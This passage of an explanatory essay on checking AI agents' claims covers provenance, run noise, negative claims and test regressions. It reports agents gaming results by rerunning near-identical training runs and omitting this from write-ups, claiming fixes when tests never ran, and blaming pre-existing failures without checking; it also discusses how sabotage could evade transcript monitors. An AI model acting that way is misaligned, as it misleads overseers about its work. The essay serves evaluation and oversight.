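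Tokens can also carry other information, such as who may see a record. In one of Amsterdamer and colleagues' examples, the largest of three salaries is 30 for a user cleared to see secret rows and 10 for a user who isn't. If the fifth training log were confidential, an outside reader of the invented report could confirm only a reduction of 0 percent.

### Claims with a threshold

Reports often compare an aggregate with a threshold, as in "training is at least 5 percent faster". In SQL, the standard database language, the HAVING clause keeps a group of rows only if their sum, count or other aggregate passes such a test. Amsterdamer and colleagues treated each comparison as a new token, to be resolved once the other tokens had numbers. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* that the comparison is never resolved in some uses, including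 calculating probabilities. They add that existing software either supported aggregates only partly or stopped at the abstract formula.

Their own method, from September 2026, works out which combinations of records would make the condition true. For "the total reduction is at least 5 percent", the answer on the invented logs is very short:

r₅

The claim holds whenever the fifth configuration is present, whatever happens to the other four, and fails whenever it is absent. The opposite claim, that the reduction is below 5 percent, has the annotation

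(r₁ or r₂ or r₃ or r₄) and not r₅.

The older polynomials had no way to express "not". Sen and colleagues express it with an extra operation called monus, a restricted form of subtraction.

Such an annotation also yields a probability that the claim is supported. Suppose each configuration's logs independently have a 10 percent chance of being unusable, perhaps because a clock failed. The claim "at least 5 percent" then has a 90 percent chance of being supported, because it depends on one configuration. If all five configurations had saved 8 percent, the headline figure would be the same, but any one of them would be enough to support the claim, and the probability would be 99.999 percent.

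The new method also accepts any aggregate function, whereas the earlier one excluded the median because it needed operations like addition, in which partial results can be merged in any order. In general the new method has to go through every combination of records, although Sen and colleagues give faster algorithms for counts, sums, minima and maxima in certain cases. They built the method into ProvSQL, which adds provenance to an ordinary database, and found the speed acceptable on a real data set. Five configurations don't require any of this, because a short script can leave out each one in turn, but the theory matters more when a report draws on thousands of results.

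### Changing the query

With tokens, the formula stays fixed and the records vary. Fact-checkers of political and sports statistics often need the reverse, because the data are public and the claim misleads through its choice of years or categories. In *Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (2014), Wu, Agarwal and colleagues model a claim as a query with parameters, then change the parameters and check whether the conclusion still holds. In a later overview, *Query Perturbation Analysis*, Yang, Agarwal and colleagues write that the database "stays the same".

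One parameter of the invented claim is the length of the jobs it covers. If the query admits jobs with original training times of up to L hours, the reduction is 0 percent for every L from 10 to just under 60, and 8 percent at L = 60. A query for jobs of more than 10 hours gives 13.3 percent. The formula is a second parameter, and using the median instead of the total gives 0 percent again. The 8 percent figure is correct in that the agent's query returns it, but it isn't representative, because nearby queries return very different figures.

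Wu and colleagues also use the method to reconstruct vague claims. When a claim gives no formula, a reader with the logs can try plausible ones and find that only the reduction in total time gives 8.0 percent. That formula is a good guess at what the agent did, but the match doesn't prove it, because with thousands of results and dozens of possible formulas, some query will match almost any figure by accident.

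Perturbation is also open to cherry-picking. A hostile reader can nearly always find some cut of the data in which an improvement disappears, so somebody has to decide which alternative queries are reasonable, preferably before seeing their results. Choosing them is easy for the invented logs and leads to a better sentence: "The 60-hour configuration finished 8 hours sooner, and the four 10-hour configurations did not change." This is a few words longer than the original, but a reader can check each half against a few logs without averaging.

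### Would the saving appear again?

So far the ten times have been fixed facts. "The change speeds training", however, is a statement about what the change does, and readers will expect it to hold for the next run. The usual first step is a confidence interval. The five savings are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 hours, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 3.58. The standard error is 3.58/√5 = 1.6, and a 95 percent t-interval is

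1.6 ± 2.78 × 1.6, or about −2.8 to 6.0 hours.

The interval includes zero, so the five configurations do not rule out an average saving of zero or a slowdown. It would still include zero if the fifth configuration had saved 40 hours, because the standard error always equals the mean when only one difference in a set is non-zero. The calculation also assumes that the savings are a random sample from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but four zeros and an 8 do not look like one. The interval is better treated as a sign that five configurations are too few than as a measurement.

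A more basic problem is that each configuration ran only once before the change and once after. The fifth may have finished sooner because the new optimizer suits long runs, or because the machine was less busy that week. Only repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations.

Studies of model training, which measure scores rather than hours, show that a single run can be misleading. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe, changing only the seed, the number that controls a program's random choices. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar covers only the sampling of test questions. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences smaller than their method could detect.

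*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) corrects a claim from an earlier draft. One training run had produced a model that never made a certain click in 14 attempts, and the draft treated this as a limit of the method. Five runs with different seeds then gave click rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so the zero was the lowest of five widely scattered results. The same five runs nearly agreed on another skill, recognising that a task was finished, so the noise in one measurement is a poor guide to the noise in another.

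Some pipelines vary less. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three nearly identical training runs of a coding agent differed by only about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on the other. Most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the testing, not the training, which is the opposite of what the seed study found. Three runs are few, and their settings differed slightly. Still, because the two studies disagree, a project has to measure its own noise rather than borrow another project's figure.

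Once the noise is known, a power analysis gives the number of runs. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs and δ the true saving, both in percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 percent significance level, a project needs roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs before the change and as many after it. The formula gives slightly too few when n is very small. If σ is 5 percent, a saving of 8 percent takes seven or eight runs on each side, a saving of 4 percent takes about 25, and a saving of 2 percent takes about 100. Halving the effect quadruples the work. These figures fit the experience in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tested coding agents repeatedly on one task and found that ranking different set-ups takes tens of runs.

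Four runs on each side would probably be enough to confirm the invented fifth configuration's apparent saving of 13.3 percent, or 8 hours per run. Those runs would take about 450 hours of training. The project might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it, but then the report should say that the saving was seen "in one run".

Matching the runs reduces how many the comparison needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that experimenters can give both systems the same seeds, data order and splits. Part of the noise then cancels in the difference. If the paired times have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it to a quarter. For training times, using the same machine would also help. However, more repeats don't increase the variety of jobs. Even after a thousand runs of each configuration, the project would have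 tried only one long job.

Research agents can do this checking themselves. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control, first runs an unchanged program with several seeds to see how much the score varies by chance. When it finds a promising result, it repeats that run with new seeds and reports their mean in place of the original score. It drops any repeat whose training loss is more than twice the original run's, so that an overloaded machine can't distort the average. The rule is sensible and explicit, but it removes only bad runs, so it can make the mean look better than it should. A pointer to that mean should list the dropped repeats.

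### The best of ten runs

Leaving out runs is the easiest way to turn noise into a result. If n runs are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean, is

E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over all values of x. For two runs this is 0.56, for five 1.16, for ten 1.54 and for a hundred 2.51.

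Suppose the invented optimizer change does nothing, and training times vary by 5 percent from run to run. The fastest of ten runs will then be, on average, 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 percent faster than the mean. An agent could use that run to report nearly the whole invented speed-up, and its report would cite a real log with a matching hash and contain no arithmetic errors.

Omitting configurations is similarly misleading. Suppose the invented agent did leave out three configurations that the change slowed from 10 hours to 11 each. With all eight included, the total falls from 130 hours to 125, a reduction of 3.8 percent, but the mean of the percentage savings is −2.1 percent, so by that measure the change makes training slower.

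Agents have done this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The agents had no internet access.

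Neither agent came close. As they struggled, both repeatedly launched near-identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who discuss the case, add that the agents submitted the best result for each data set separately. This inflates the results more than choosing the single best run would. Suppose there are ten runs and four data sets with independent noise. Picking the run with the best average inflates that average by about 0.77 standard deviations of a single score, because averaging over four data sets halves the noise. Picking the best score on each data set inflates the average by about 1.54 and produces a set of scores that no single run achieved.

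The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. When they excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5 had no improvement left.

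Sol did have a small one, and its size again depended on the formula. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gains, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Two models on one task can't show how common the practice is, and both companies have since released newer models. In this case, Owen and Bye found the reruns in the agents' transcripts, and someone who read only Sol's write-up would have had no reason to look for them. A pointer for an aggregate claim should therefore list every run that the agent started, including the crashed and discarded ones, with the reason for each omission. The list is more trustworthy if the program that launches the runs writes it, because a run that the agent forgets to report will still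 be listed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the best run on its own "the luckiest draw" and recommends publishing every run's score with the mean and standard deviation.

There are good reasons to report the best run, as long as the claim is about the best run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can find new ideas for scientific problems, and deliberately looks at their best attempt. On one problem, the agent found the key insight in only two of four runs, but that was enough because everyone can use an insight once it has been found. On another, the four runs gave improvements of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.3 percent. The best of these is mostly luck, so the fair summary is the mean of 0.5 percent with its equally large standard deviation.

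*Identical Runs, Different Results* similarly distinguishes choosing a product from ranking the systems that make it. A team can use the best of ten trained models for years, but the fastest of ten training runs doesn't make the next run any faster. A few attempts are usually enough to get a good product, provided that somebody first checks that each attempt followed the rules. The winner still needs a fresh test, because the score that got it chosen is probably too high. The researchers tested the products on data from a later year, which showed how much the original year's scores had overstated each gain.

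## Negative claims: when finding nothing shows that nothing is there

A full list of runs lets a reader check whether an average leaves any out. Negative claims depend on such lists even more, because something that never happened leaves no record to cite. The reader can only search the evidence, find no record of it, and judge whether there would be one if it had happened.

### What the evidence has to cover

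Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of a fictional conference, MLConf 2024. Somebody wants to know whether any paper there, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The reader has a list of titles, and none of them contains the phrase. The right answer depends on where the list came from:

| Source of the list | Complete for its own scope? | Scope includes every track? | Right answer |
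|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The titles are the same in all three cases. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence E describes. Finding nothing justifies the answer "no" only if

E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E).

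The keyword search fails the first condition and the main-track index fails the second. Containment depends on meaning, so similar wording doesn't establish it. For example, a complete index of the 2023 conference is useless for a question about 2024, even though its title is almost the same as that of the right index.

Someone who holds only the main-track index can still claim that no main-track paper had the phrase in its title. Narrowing a negative claim to fit the evidence is often the easiest way to repair it, and an agent can do it without running anything new.

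Database researchers have two conventions for missing entries. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database lacks is false. An airline can safely treat its booking system this way, since a passenger who isn't in it has no seat. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the database lacks is unknown. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) deals with large collections of facts that nobody expects to be complete. A missing entry in such a collection isn't enough to justify a "no", so the survey covers two remedies. Maintainers can add explicit negative facts, or they can add completeness assertions, which are formal statements that the data are complete for some part of the world. The condition above works like a completeness assertion, because it applies the closed-world assumption inside S(E) and the open-world assumption everywhere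 else.

Choosing the wrong convention can greatly change a result. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the articles' claims against other sources. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of the claims, contradicted 1.2 percent, and left 30.5 percent unsettled. A closed-world reader would conclude that nearly a third of the claims were false. But Wikipedia is incomplete, so many of the unsettled claims may well be true.

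### CROWN-QA

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, to test whether language models apply the containment rule. In every item, the evidence lacks what the question asks about. The model must answer either "unknown" or "certified negative", which means that the evidence justifies a "no".

The main part consists of 2,500 pairs of synthetic items about student records, grant rules, drug warnings, legal rules and catalogues. The two items in a pair share a question and listed facts, and differ only in what the text conveys about coverage. In one item, the evidence covers the question's whole scope. In the other, it is either partial (half of the pairs) or complete only for the wrong scope (the other half). Some items state outright that a list is complete, while others paraphrase this or only name the type of source. A fourth group mentions a complete source without establishing that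 the displayed list covers the question.

A model can make two kinds of error. Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence settles it. The table gives both rates in percent, with over-closure first:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
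| Containment rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Without the rule, every model answered "no" too often. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning each helped, but a simple instruction to be careful mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt reduced its over-closure from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised its under-closure from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

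The certificate is a form that the model fills in instead of giving an answer. It has one field for the scope of the question, one for what the evidence covers and how completely, and a final true-or-false field for whether the evidence covers the question. Compared with only stating the rule, the certificate reduced Qwen's over-closure and Haiku's under-closure and left their other error rates almost unchanged. It made Gemma worse, raising its over-closure by 11 percentage points.

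A certificate also shows where a wrong answer began. Min and colleagues identified the first incorrect field in each faulty certificate. For all three models, it was most often the description of what the evidence covered (45 to 72 percent of cases). The models had less trouble working out what the question was about.

In the hardest items, the only clue to whether a list is complete is the type of source named. In one pair, the titles come from either the "master index" or the "highlights digest" of a conference. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered 93 percent of the complete items of this type correctly but only 22 percent of the partial ones, and Gemma answered 99 and 7 percent correctly. The models' usual mistake was to answer "no" based on the digest. The answer key is debatable for the index, since a sentence saying that a master index lists certain titles doesn't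 strictly rule out others, but that would only excuse answering "unknown" about the index. Agents' working files have the same problem, because logs rarely include a statement of what they cover and the reader has only their names to go by.

A second part of the benchmark uses real conference proceedings and drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The full section justifies a "no", but a single subsection or the highlights page does not. With certificates, all three models almost always treated the question as open when given a complete but narrower source. Incomplete lists of paper titles were much harder. Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 92 percent of them, Haiku for 12 percent and Gemma for 2 percent.

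All three are small models, much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and better ones may make fewer of these errors. But developers often use small models for routine checking because they are cheap, so the results matter for anyone who plans to have one approve negative claims.

### Noticing what is missing

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler skill in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list the missing ones. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The score, F1, combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists) with precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

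Additions were much easier to spot. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. They suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because a gap contains no text to attend to. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7 percent on average, which fits this explanation. Placeholders are no use as a remedy, however, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

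A later result suggests that the weakness depends a lot on the set-up. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which is mainly about describing benchmarks in a standard format, reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code, for an average of 81.1. The researchers had processed the test items in batches of 80, checked that each batch's output had the right number of items in the right order, and rerun some batches. Their first run, without batches or checks, went much worse. The low score on code came from false alarms. The model found 99.9 percent of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per item when fewer than four were missing. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has the original 2025 models at the top.

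An ordinary file-comparison program would get all of these items right. A summary is harder to check because there is no original to compare it with line by line. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI systems write clinical notes from recorded consultations. They removed a fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and asked model judges to score each flawed note and the intact version. Depending on the judge's design, the flawed note got the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in 50 to 63 percent when one had been removed. Chance would give 50 percent.

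Changing the wording of the prompt or taking votes among judges did not fix this. It helped to list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check whether each one appears in the note. This replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a search for specific facts. But the two methods that did this still caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to machine judges.

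This method needs a complete list of things to look for, and models are poor at writing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Four Qwen models of different sizes scored between 0.60 and 0.77 (F1 on a scale from 0 to 1) when they judged one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list every word that fit. When they wrote the rule as a program instead, they scored about 0.99. Giving a model time to reason can also close the gap, as it did for GPT-5.1. An agent should therefore write the selection rule and let a program produce the list. A model that reviews a finished list does not reliably catch its errors. After subtracting false alarms, the reviewing models in the same study detected 30 percent of wrongly added items and 9 percent of missing ones, and the 9 percent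 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Why a result is missing

A database can explain its own negative answers. Lee, Köhler and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation*, use a table of train connections between New York, Washington DC, Chicago and Seattle. Their query looks for journeys with exactly one change where no direct train exists:

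Q(X, Y) holds if, for some city Z, the table has trains from X to Z and from Z to Y, but none from X to Y.

The result includes New York to Seattle, because a traveller can change in Washington or Chicago, but it doesn't include Seattle to New York. Database researchers call an explanation of such an absence why-not provenance. To give one, the system has to try every possible value of Z, the city where the traveller changes, and show that each one fails. Washington fails because the table has no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington to New York. Chicago also fails, as do Seattle and New York themselves.

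A positive answer needs only one route with every leg present, while a negative answer requires every possible route to fail. One missing leg is enough to rule out a route, but the explanation must cover all of them, so it grows with the number of possibilities. A negative claim therefore can't have a small witness like those that Cheney and colleagues define for positive results. With a thousand cities, there would be a thousand values of Z to try, and a query that allowed two changes would have a million combinations.

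The possibilities also have to be finite. In an open world, the traveller might change at a station that nobody has entered in the table, and the explanation would never end. Lee and colleagues therefore let the user specify a domain for each column, meaning the values that count as possible. The user has to choose these domains carefully. If the table also had a column of ticket prices and the domain for stations included every value in the database, the system would treat each price as a possible station and explain why the traveller can't change trains there.

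The explanation accounts for the answer computed from the table, which may be wrong about the railway. If the table omits a train that runs, every step of the explanation can be correct and the traveller can still get to New York. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018), a longer version of the work, adds a third status for facts whose truth is undetermined. A single explanation then represents a set of explanations, one for each way the undetermined facts could turn out, and a reader can see which missing train would change the answer.

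### Proving absence with two neighbours

Trying every possibility is sometimes unnecessary. The internet's Domain Name System translates names such as www.example.org into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that nobody can forge an answer. The owner of a domain can sign the records of existing names in advance, but can't sign a denial for every nonexistent name that somebody might type.

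The solution is to sort the names and sign each pair of neighbours, in what is called an NSEC record. Suppose a domain contains exactly four names, which begin with alder, birch, maple and willow. A user asks for oak, and the server returns a signed record showing that the name after maple is willow. The user's software checks the signature and checks that

maple < oak < willow

in alphabetical order. If both checks succeed, the domain has no entry for oak. A full reply must also rule out a wildcard, an entry that matches many names at once. The last name's record points back to the first, so four signed records are enough to deny every other possible name.

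This works only for a closed, ordered set. An owner who didn't know all the names couldn't truthfully sign that maple and willow are neighbours. Without an order there would be no neighbours, and the server would have to send the whole list. The owner may also add oak tomorrow, so every signature has an expiry date.

An agent's runs could have the same kind of proof. If the program that launches them numbers them consecutively and includes the previous entry's number in each signed entry, then entries 41 and 42 prove that the launcher recorded no run between them. A run could still have happened without being recorded. The domain owner's list doesn't have this problem, because a name exists in the domain only if the owner lists it.

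### What a clean sample rules out

Nobody can sort an agent's transcripts by whether the agent misbehaved. Somebody has to read them, and often there are too many. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, draws 1,000 at random, and finds no case of sabotage. If a share p of all transcripts contained sabotage, the chance of a clean sample would be about

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003, so at 95 percent confidence, up to 0.3 percent of the transcripts, or about 300, could still contain sabotage. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit for a clean sample of n cases is about 3/n.

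The rule assumes that the reader recognises every case. If a detector catches only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to 300/0.8, or about 375. More generally, let N be the number of transcripts, n the number that the detector reads, d its detection rate and K the number of real cases. If the detector misses cases independently of each other, the chance of finding nothing is roughly

(1 − d · n/N)ᴷ.

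The table shows the largest K that a search of the 100,000 transcripts that finds nothing cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence. The last column uses the higher of the two detection rates that Fox and colleagues measured for omissions in clinical notes.

| Transcripts read | Detector catches every case | Catches 80 percent | Catches 37 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | about 375 | about 810 |
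| 10,000 | 28 | 35 | 79 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If a detector that catches 80 percent of cases reads all 100,000 transcripts, it has a 20 percent chance of missing a single case and a 4 percent chance (0.2²) of missing both of two cases. At 95 percent confidence, a clean result therefore rules out two or more cases but not one. Ruling out a single case takes a detection rate of at least 95 percent, however many transcripts there are. Sampling is even less suited to this, because a perfect reader would have to read 95,000 transcripts. A small clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a rare but serious event didn't occur.

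Independence is a strong assumption. Perhaps the detector misses 20 percent of cases because it can't recognize one way of hiding sabotage. If a single agent committed all the sabotage and used that trick every time, the detector would miss every case, whether there were one or fifty. The chance of finding nothing would stay at 20 percent for any K, so even a search of every transcript that found nothing could not rule out any number of cases at 95 percent confidence.

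The detection rate is also an estimate. Developers usually measure it by planting known cases and counting how many the detector finds. If it finds 40 of 50, the rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. At 67 percent, a full search that finds nothing can rule out three or more cases, but not two. Planted cases may also be easier to find than real ones. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A benchmark made only of complete removals would therefore leave out many of the forms that real omissions take. When they moved to notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds they had set on the benchmark carried over.

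Detectors also raise false alarms, so a large search almost always flags something. The more cautious method in Fox and colleagues' study had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent, so it would flag 2,700 of 100,000 clean transcripts. If the developer then reports no sabotage, someone has reviewed those flags and dismissed them all. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses one real case in ten lowers the overall detection rate from 80 to 72 percent, which is enough to bring two cases back within the limit.

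### The fields of the pointer

A negative claim can use the derivation record described earlier, with the list of cases as its inputs and an empty list as its output. It needs some extra information, because a search can run exactly as intended and still return an empty list when it should not. For the 100,000 transcripts, the pointer might contain these entries, all invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
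| Scope | All transcripts from the developer's internal coding agents in October |
| List of cases | 100,000 transcript identifiers with hashes, and the program that produced the list |
| Search method | The detector's version and instructions, the definition of sabotage, and the procedure for reviewing flags |
| Measured detection rate | 40 of 50 planted cases found, with a description of how the developer made them |
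| Failures and exclusions | 500 transcripts that the detector could not read, and 2,700 flags that reviewers dismissed, with reasons |

A reader can use the scope and the list to test the two conditions from the conference example. The program that made the list shows whether the list is complete, and comparing the scope with the claim shows whether the claim is broader than the scope. The search method serves the same purpose as the diligent search that Rule 803(10) requires in American courts. A reader needs the detection rate to calculate what an empty result rules out.

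The 500 unreadable transcripts may matter most. Each could contain sabotage, so in the worst case there are 500 undetected cases, far more than the detector is likely to have missed in the other 99,500. The developer should either find another way to read these transcripts or exclude them from the claim.

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested its safety. Suppose a card says, "We found no evidence of sabotage in our agents' transcripts." This sentence gives a vague scope and leaves the other four fields empty. It would be true even if the developer had read only ten transcripts, or none. With the pointer above, the card could report that a detector that found 40 of 50 planted cases had searched 99,500 transcripts from October, and that reviewers had dismissed all 2,700 of its flags. That sounds less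 reassuring, but readers can work out what it excludes.

Min and colleagues' paper contains an example of each kind. To build the part of CROWN-QA that uses real documents, they had to be sure that the phrase in each question was absent from the text shown to the model. They searched a closed set of texts (1,599 items) for exact matches after normalising the text, and removed any item that failed the check. If an exact phrase is present, such a search finds it practically 100 percent of the time. They also write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first controlled benchmark to isolate this skill, which implies that no earlier one exists. They support this by comparing CROWN-QA with six earlier lines of work, but they don't describe how they searched for others. Since nobody has a complete list of benchmarks, they could hardly make a stronger claim than "to our knowledge".

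## What "no tests regressed" says and what test results support

In the invented report, "no tests regressed" and "the bug stems from the optimizer change" can both be true if none of the 2,400 tests resumes training from a checkpoint and checks the loss. They seem to contradict each other because the first sounds as if the optimizer change broke nothing, while according to the second, it caused a loss spike that didn't happen before.

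"No tests regressed" has at least three readings, and each needs different evidence:

| Reading | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No test in a named suite went from pass to fail | A result for every test before the change and another after it |
| No test would fail if somebody ran the suite again | Many repeated runs of the same code |
| Nothing that worked before has broken | Tests that would catch every possible fault, which no real project has |

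A project can check whether any test in the named suite regressed by comparing two files of test results. Repeated runs can make a later failure unlikely but can't rule it out. Tests alone can't show that nothing has broken, because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour.

A writer summarizing test results can easily replace the narrow reading with the broad one. Shortening "no tests regressed" to "no regressions" makes a much larger claim, because "regression" usually refers to behaviour. Details such as which tests ran are also easy to cut when the reader wants to know whether the change is safe. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, measured a similar problem. Two models interpreted records of software checks, some of them incomplete. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct. However, of 128 expected responses, 16 misreported facts about the run,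 and another 11 got the facts right but claimed more than the check covered.

### Comparing results test by test

Benchmarks for coding agents usually sort tests by their results on two versions of a program. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, use the standard terms. A fail-to-pass test fails before a change and passes after it, so it checks new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes on both versions and checks existing behaviour. On the narrow reading, "no tests regressed" means that every test that passed before the change is a pass-to-pass test. With T for the suite, a script can list the exceptions:

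R = {t in T : t passed before, and t did not pass after}.

The claim holds if R is empty. The condition is "did not pass" rather than "failed" because a test can stop passing without failing. Suppose all 2,400 invented tests passed before the optimizer change, and the test runner now prints "2,377 passed, 0 failed". The 2,400 tests might have fared like this:

| Result after the change | Tests |
|---|---|
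| Passed under the same name | 2,371 |
| Passed under a new name | 6 |
| Skipped | 12 |
| Deleted | 4 |
| Never reached, because a test file failed to load | 7 |

The agent could truthfully write that every test that ran had passed, but the script would still list 29 tests. A person can clear the six renamed ones by checking that they still test the same thing, but the other 23 produced no evidence. Some may have been deleted for good reasons, which the report should give. An accurate sentence would be: "Of 2,400 tests that passed before, 2,377 still pass, six of them under new names, and 23 did not run."

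The graders in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) apply the strict rule. They run the same list of tests on the code the agent received and the code it submitted, and count only a literal pass, so skipping, deleting or renaming a test can't help. They also restore the test files from protected copies before each run. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) similarly checks that an agent hasn't modified any test files.

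Tests that never ran are easy to overlook because the change being tested can stop them from running. In one of Gao's cases, an agent edited a function in the web framework Django and used a name that the file had not imported. Django's test runner calls that function during startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested sets of tests. The agent claimed a fix anyway. When Gao used the original function for startup and then switched back to the edited one, the tests ran and failed. In another case, a helper program reported "all tests clean" on a machine where the test runner was missing. Gao records such outcomes as unknown, which is a better label than pass or fail.

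The results from before the change matter just as much, because a test that was already failing hasn't regressed. Agents often say a test was already failing without checking. Wang and colleagues found 367 cases in which an agent finished a piece of work with its last test run failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those.

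### Tests that sometimes fail

Some tests pass and fail at random on identical code, perhaps because they depend on timing or on the order in which they run. Developers call them flaky. Suppose 24 of the 2,400 invented tests each fail 5 percent of the time, independently of each other. The chance of a clean run is

0.95²⁴ = 0.29,

even if nobody has changed anything. A comparison of one run before the change with one run after it is also unreliable. Each flaky test has a 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 percent chance of passing first and failing second, so the chance that at least one of the 24 appears to regress is 69 percent. An agent that simply reran the suite until everything passed would need three or four attempts on average, and should report them all.

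Many projects therefore retry a failed test and accept it if any of three attempts passes. A flaky test then fails all three attempts only 0.05³ of the time, and the whole suite passes in 99.7 percent of runs. But retries hide intermittent faults equally well. If the optimizer change introduced a fault that made one test fail 20 percent of the time, all three attempts would fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the fault would go undetected 99 percent of the time. Even a fault that appeared in half of all runs would go undetected 87.5 percent of the time.

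It is better to repeat the suite a fixed number of times and keep every result. Fourteen runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from a fault that appears 20 percent of the time, while a fault that appears 5 percent of the time needs 59 runs for the same chance. For a test that was already flaky, the project has to compare failure rates. If the test used to fail 5 percent of the time and the new fault adds an independent 20 percent chance, it now fails 24 percent of the time, or about five times in 20 runs instead of one. Running a large suite 59 times takes a lot of computing time, so most projects will run it fewer times, and they can report how many.

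When Cuadron and Gupta built their benchmark, they removed any task whose results changed between identical runs, on the principle that "a pass on rerun proves nondeterminism, never acceptability". Even so, 60 of the 4,787 failures they later recorded, about 1 percent, involved a test that passed when they ran it again. The rate will probably be higher in an ordinary project that hasn't filtered out its flaky tests.

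### A pointer for the comparison

For the invented claim, a pointer that supports the narrow reading could contain these entries:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Commits | The commit just before the optimizer change and the commit that contains it |
| Suite | The names of all 2,400 tests, the version of the test files, and the command that runs them |
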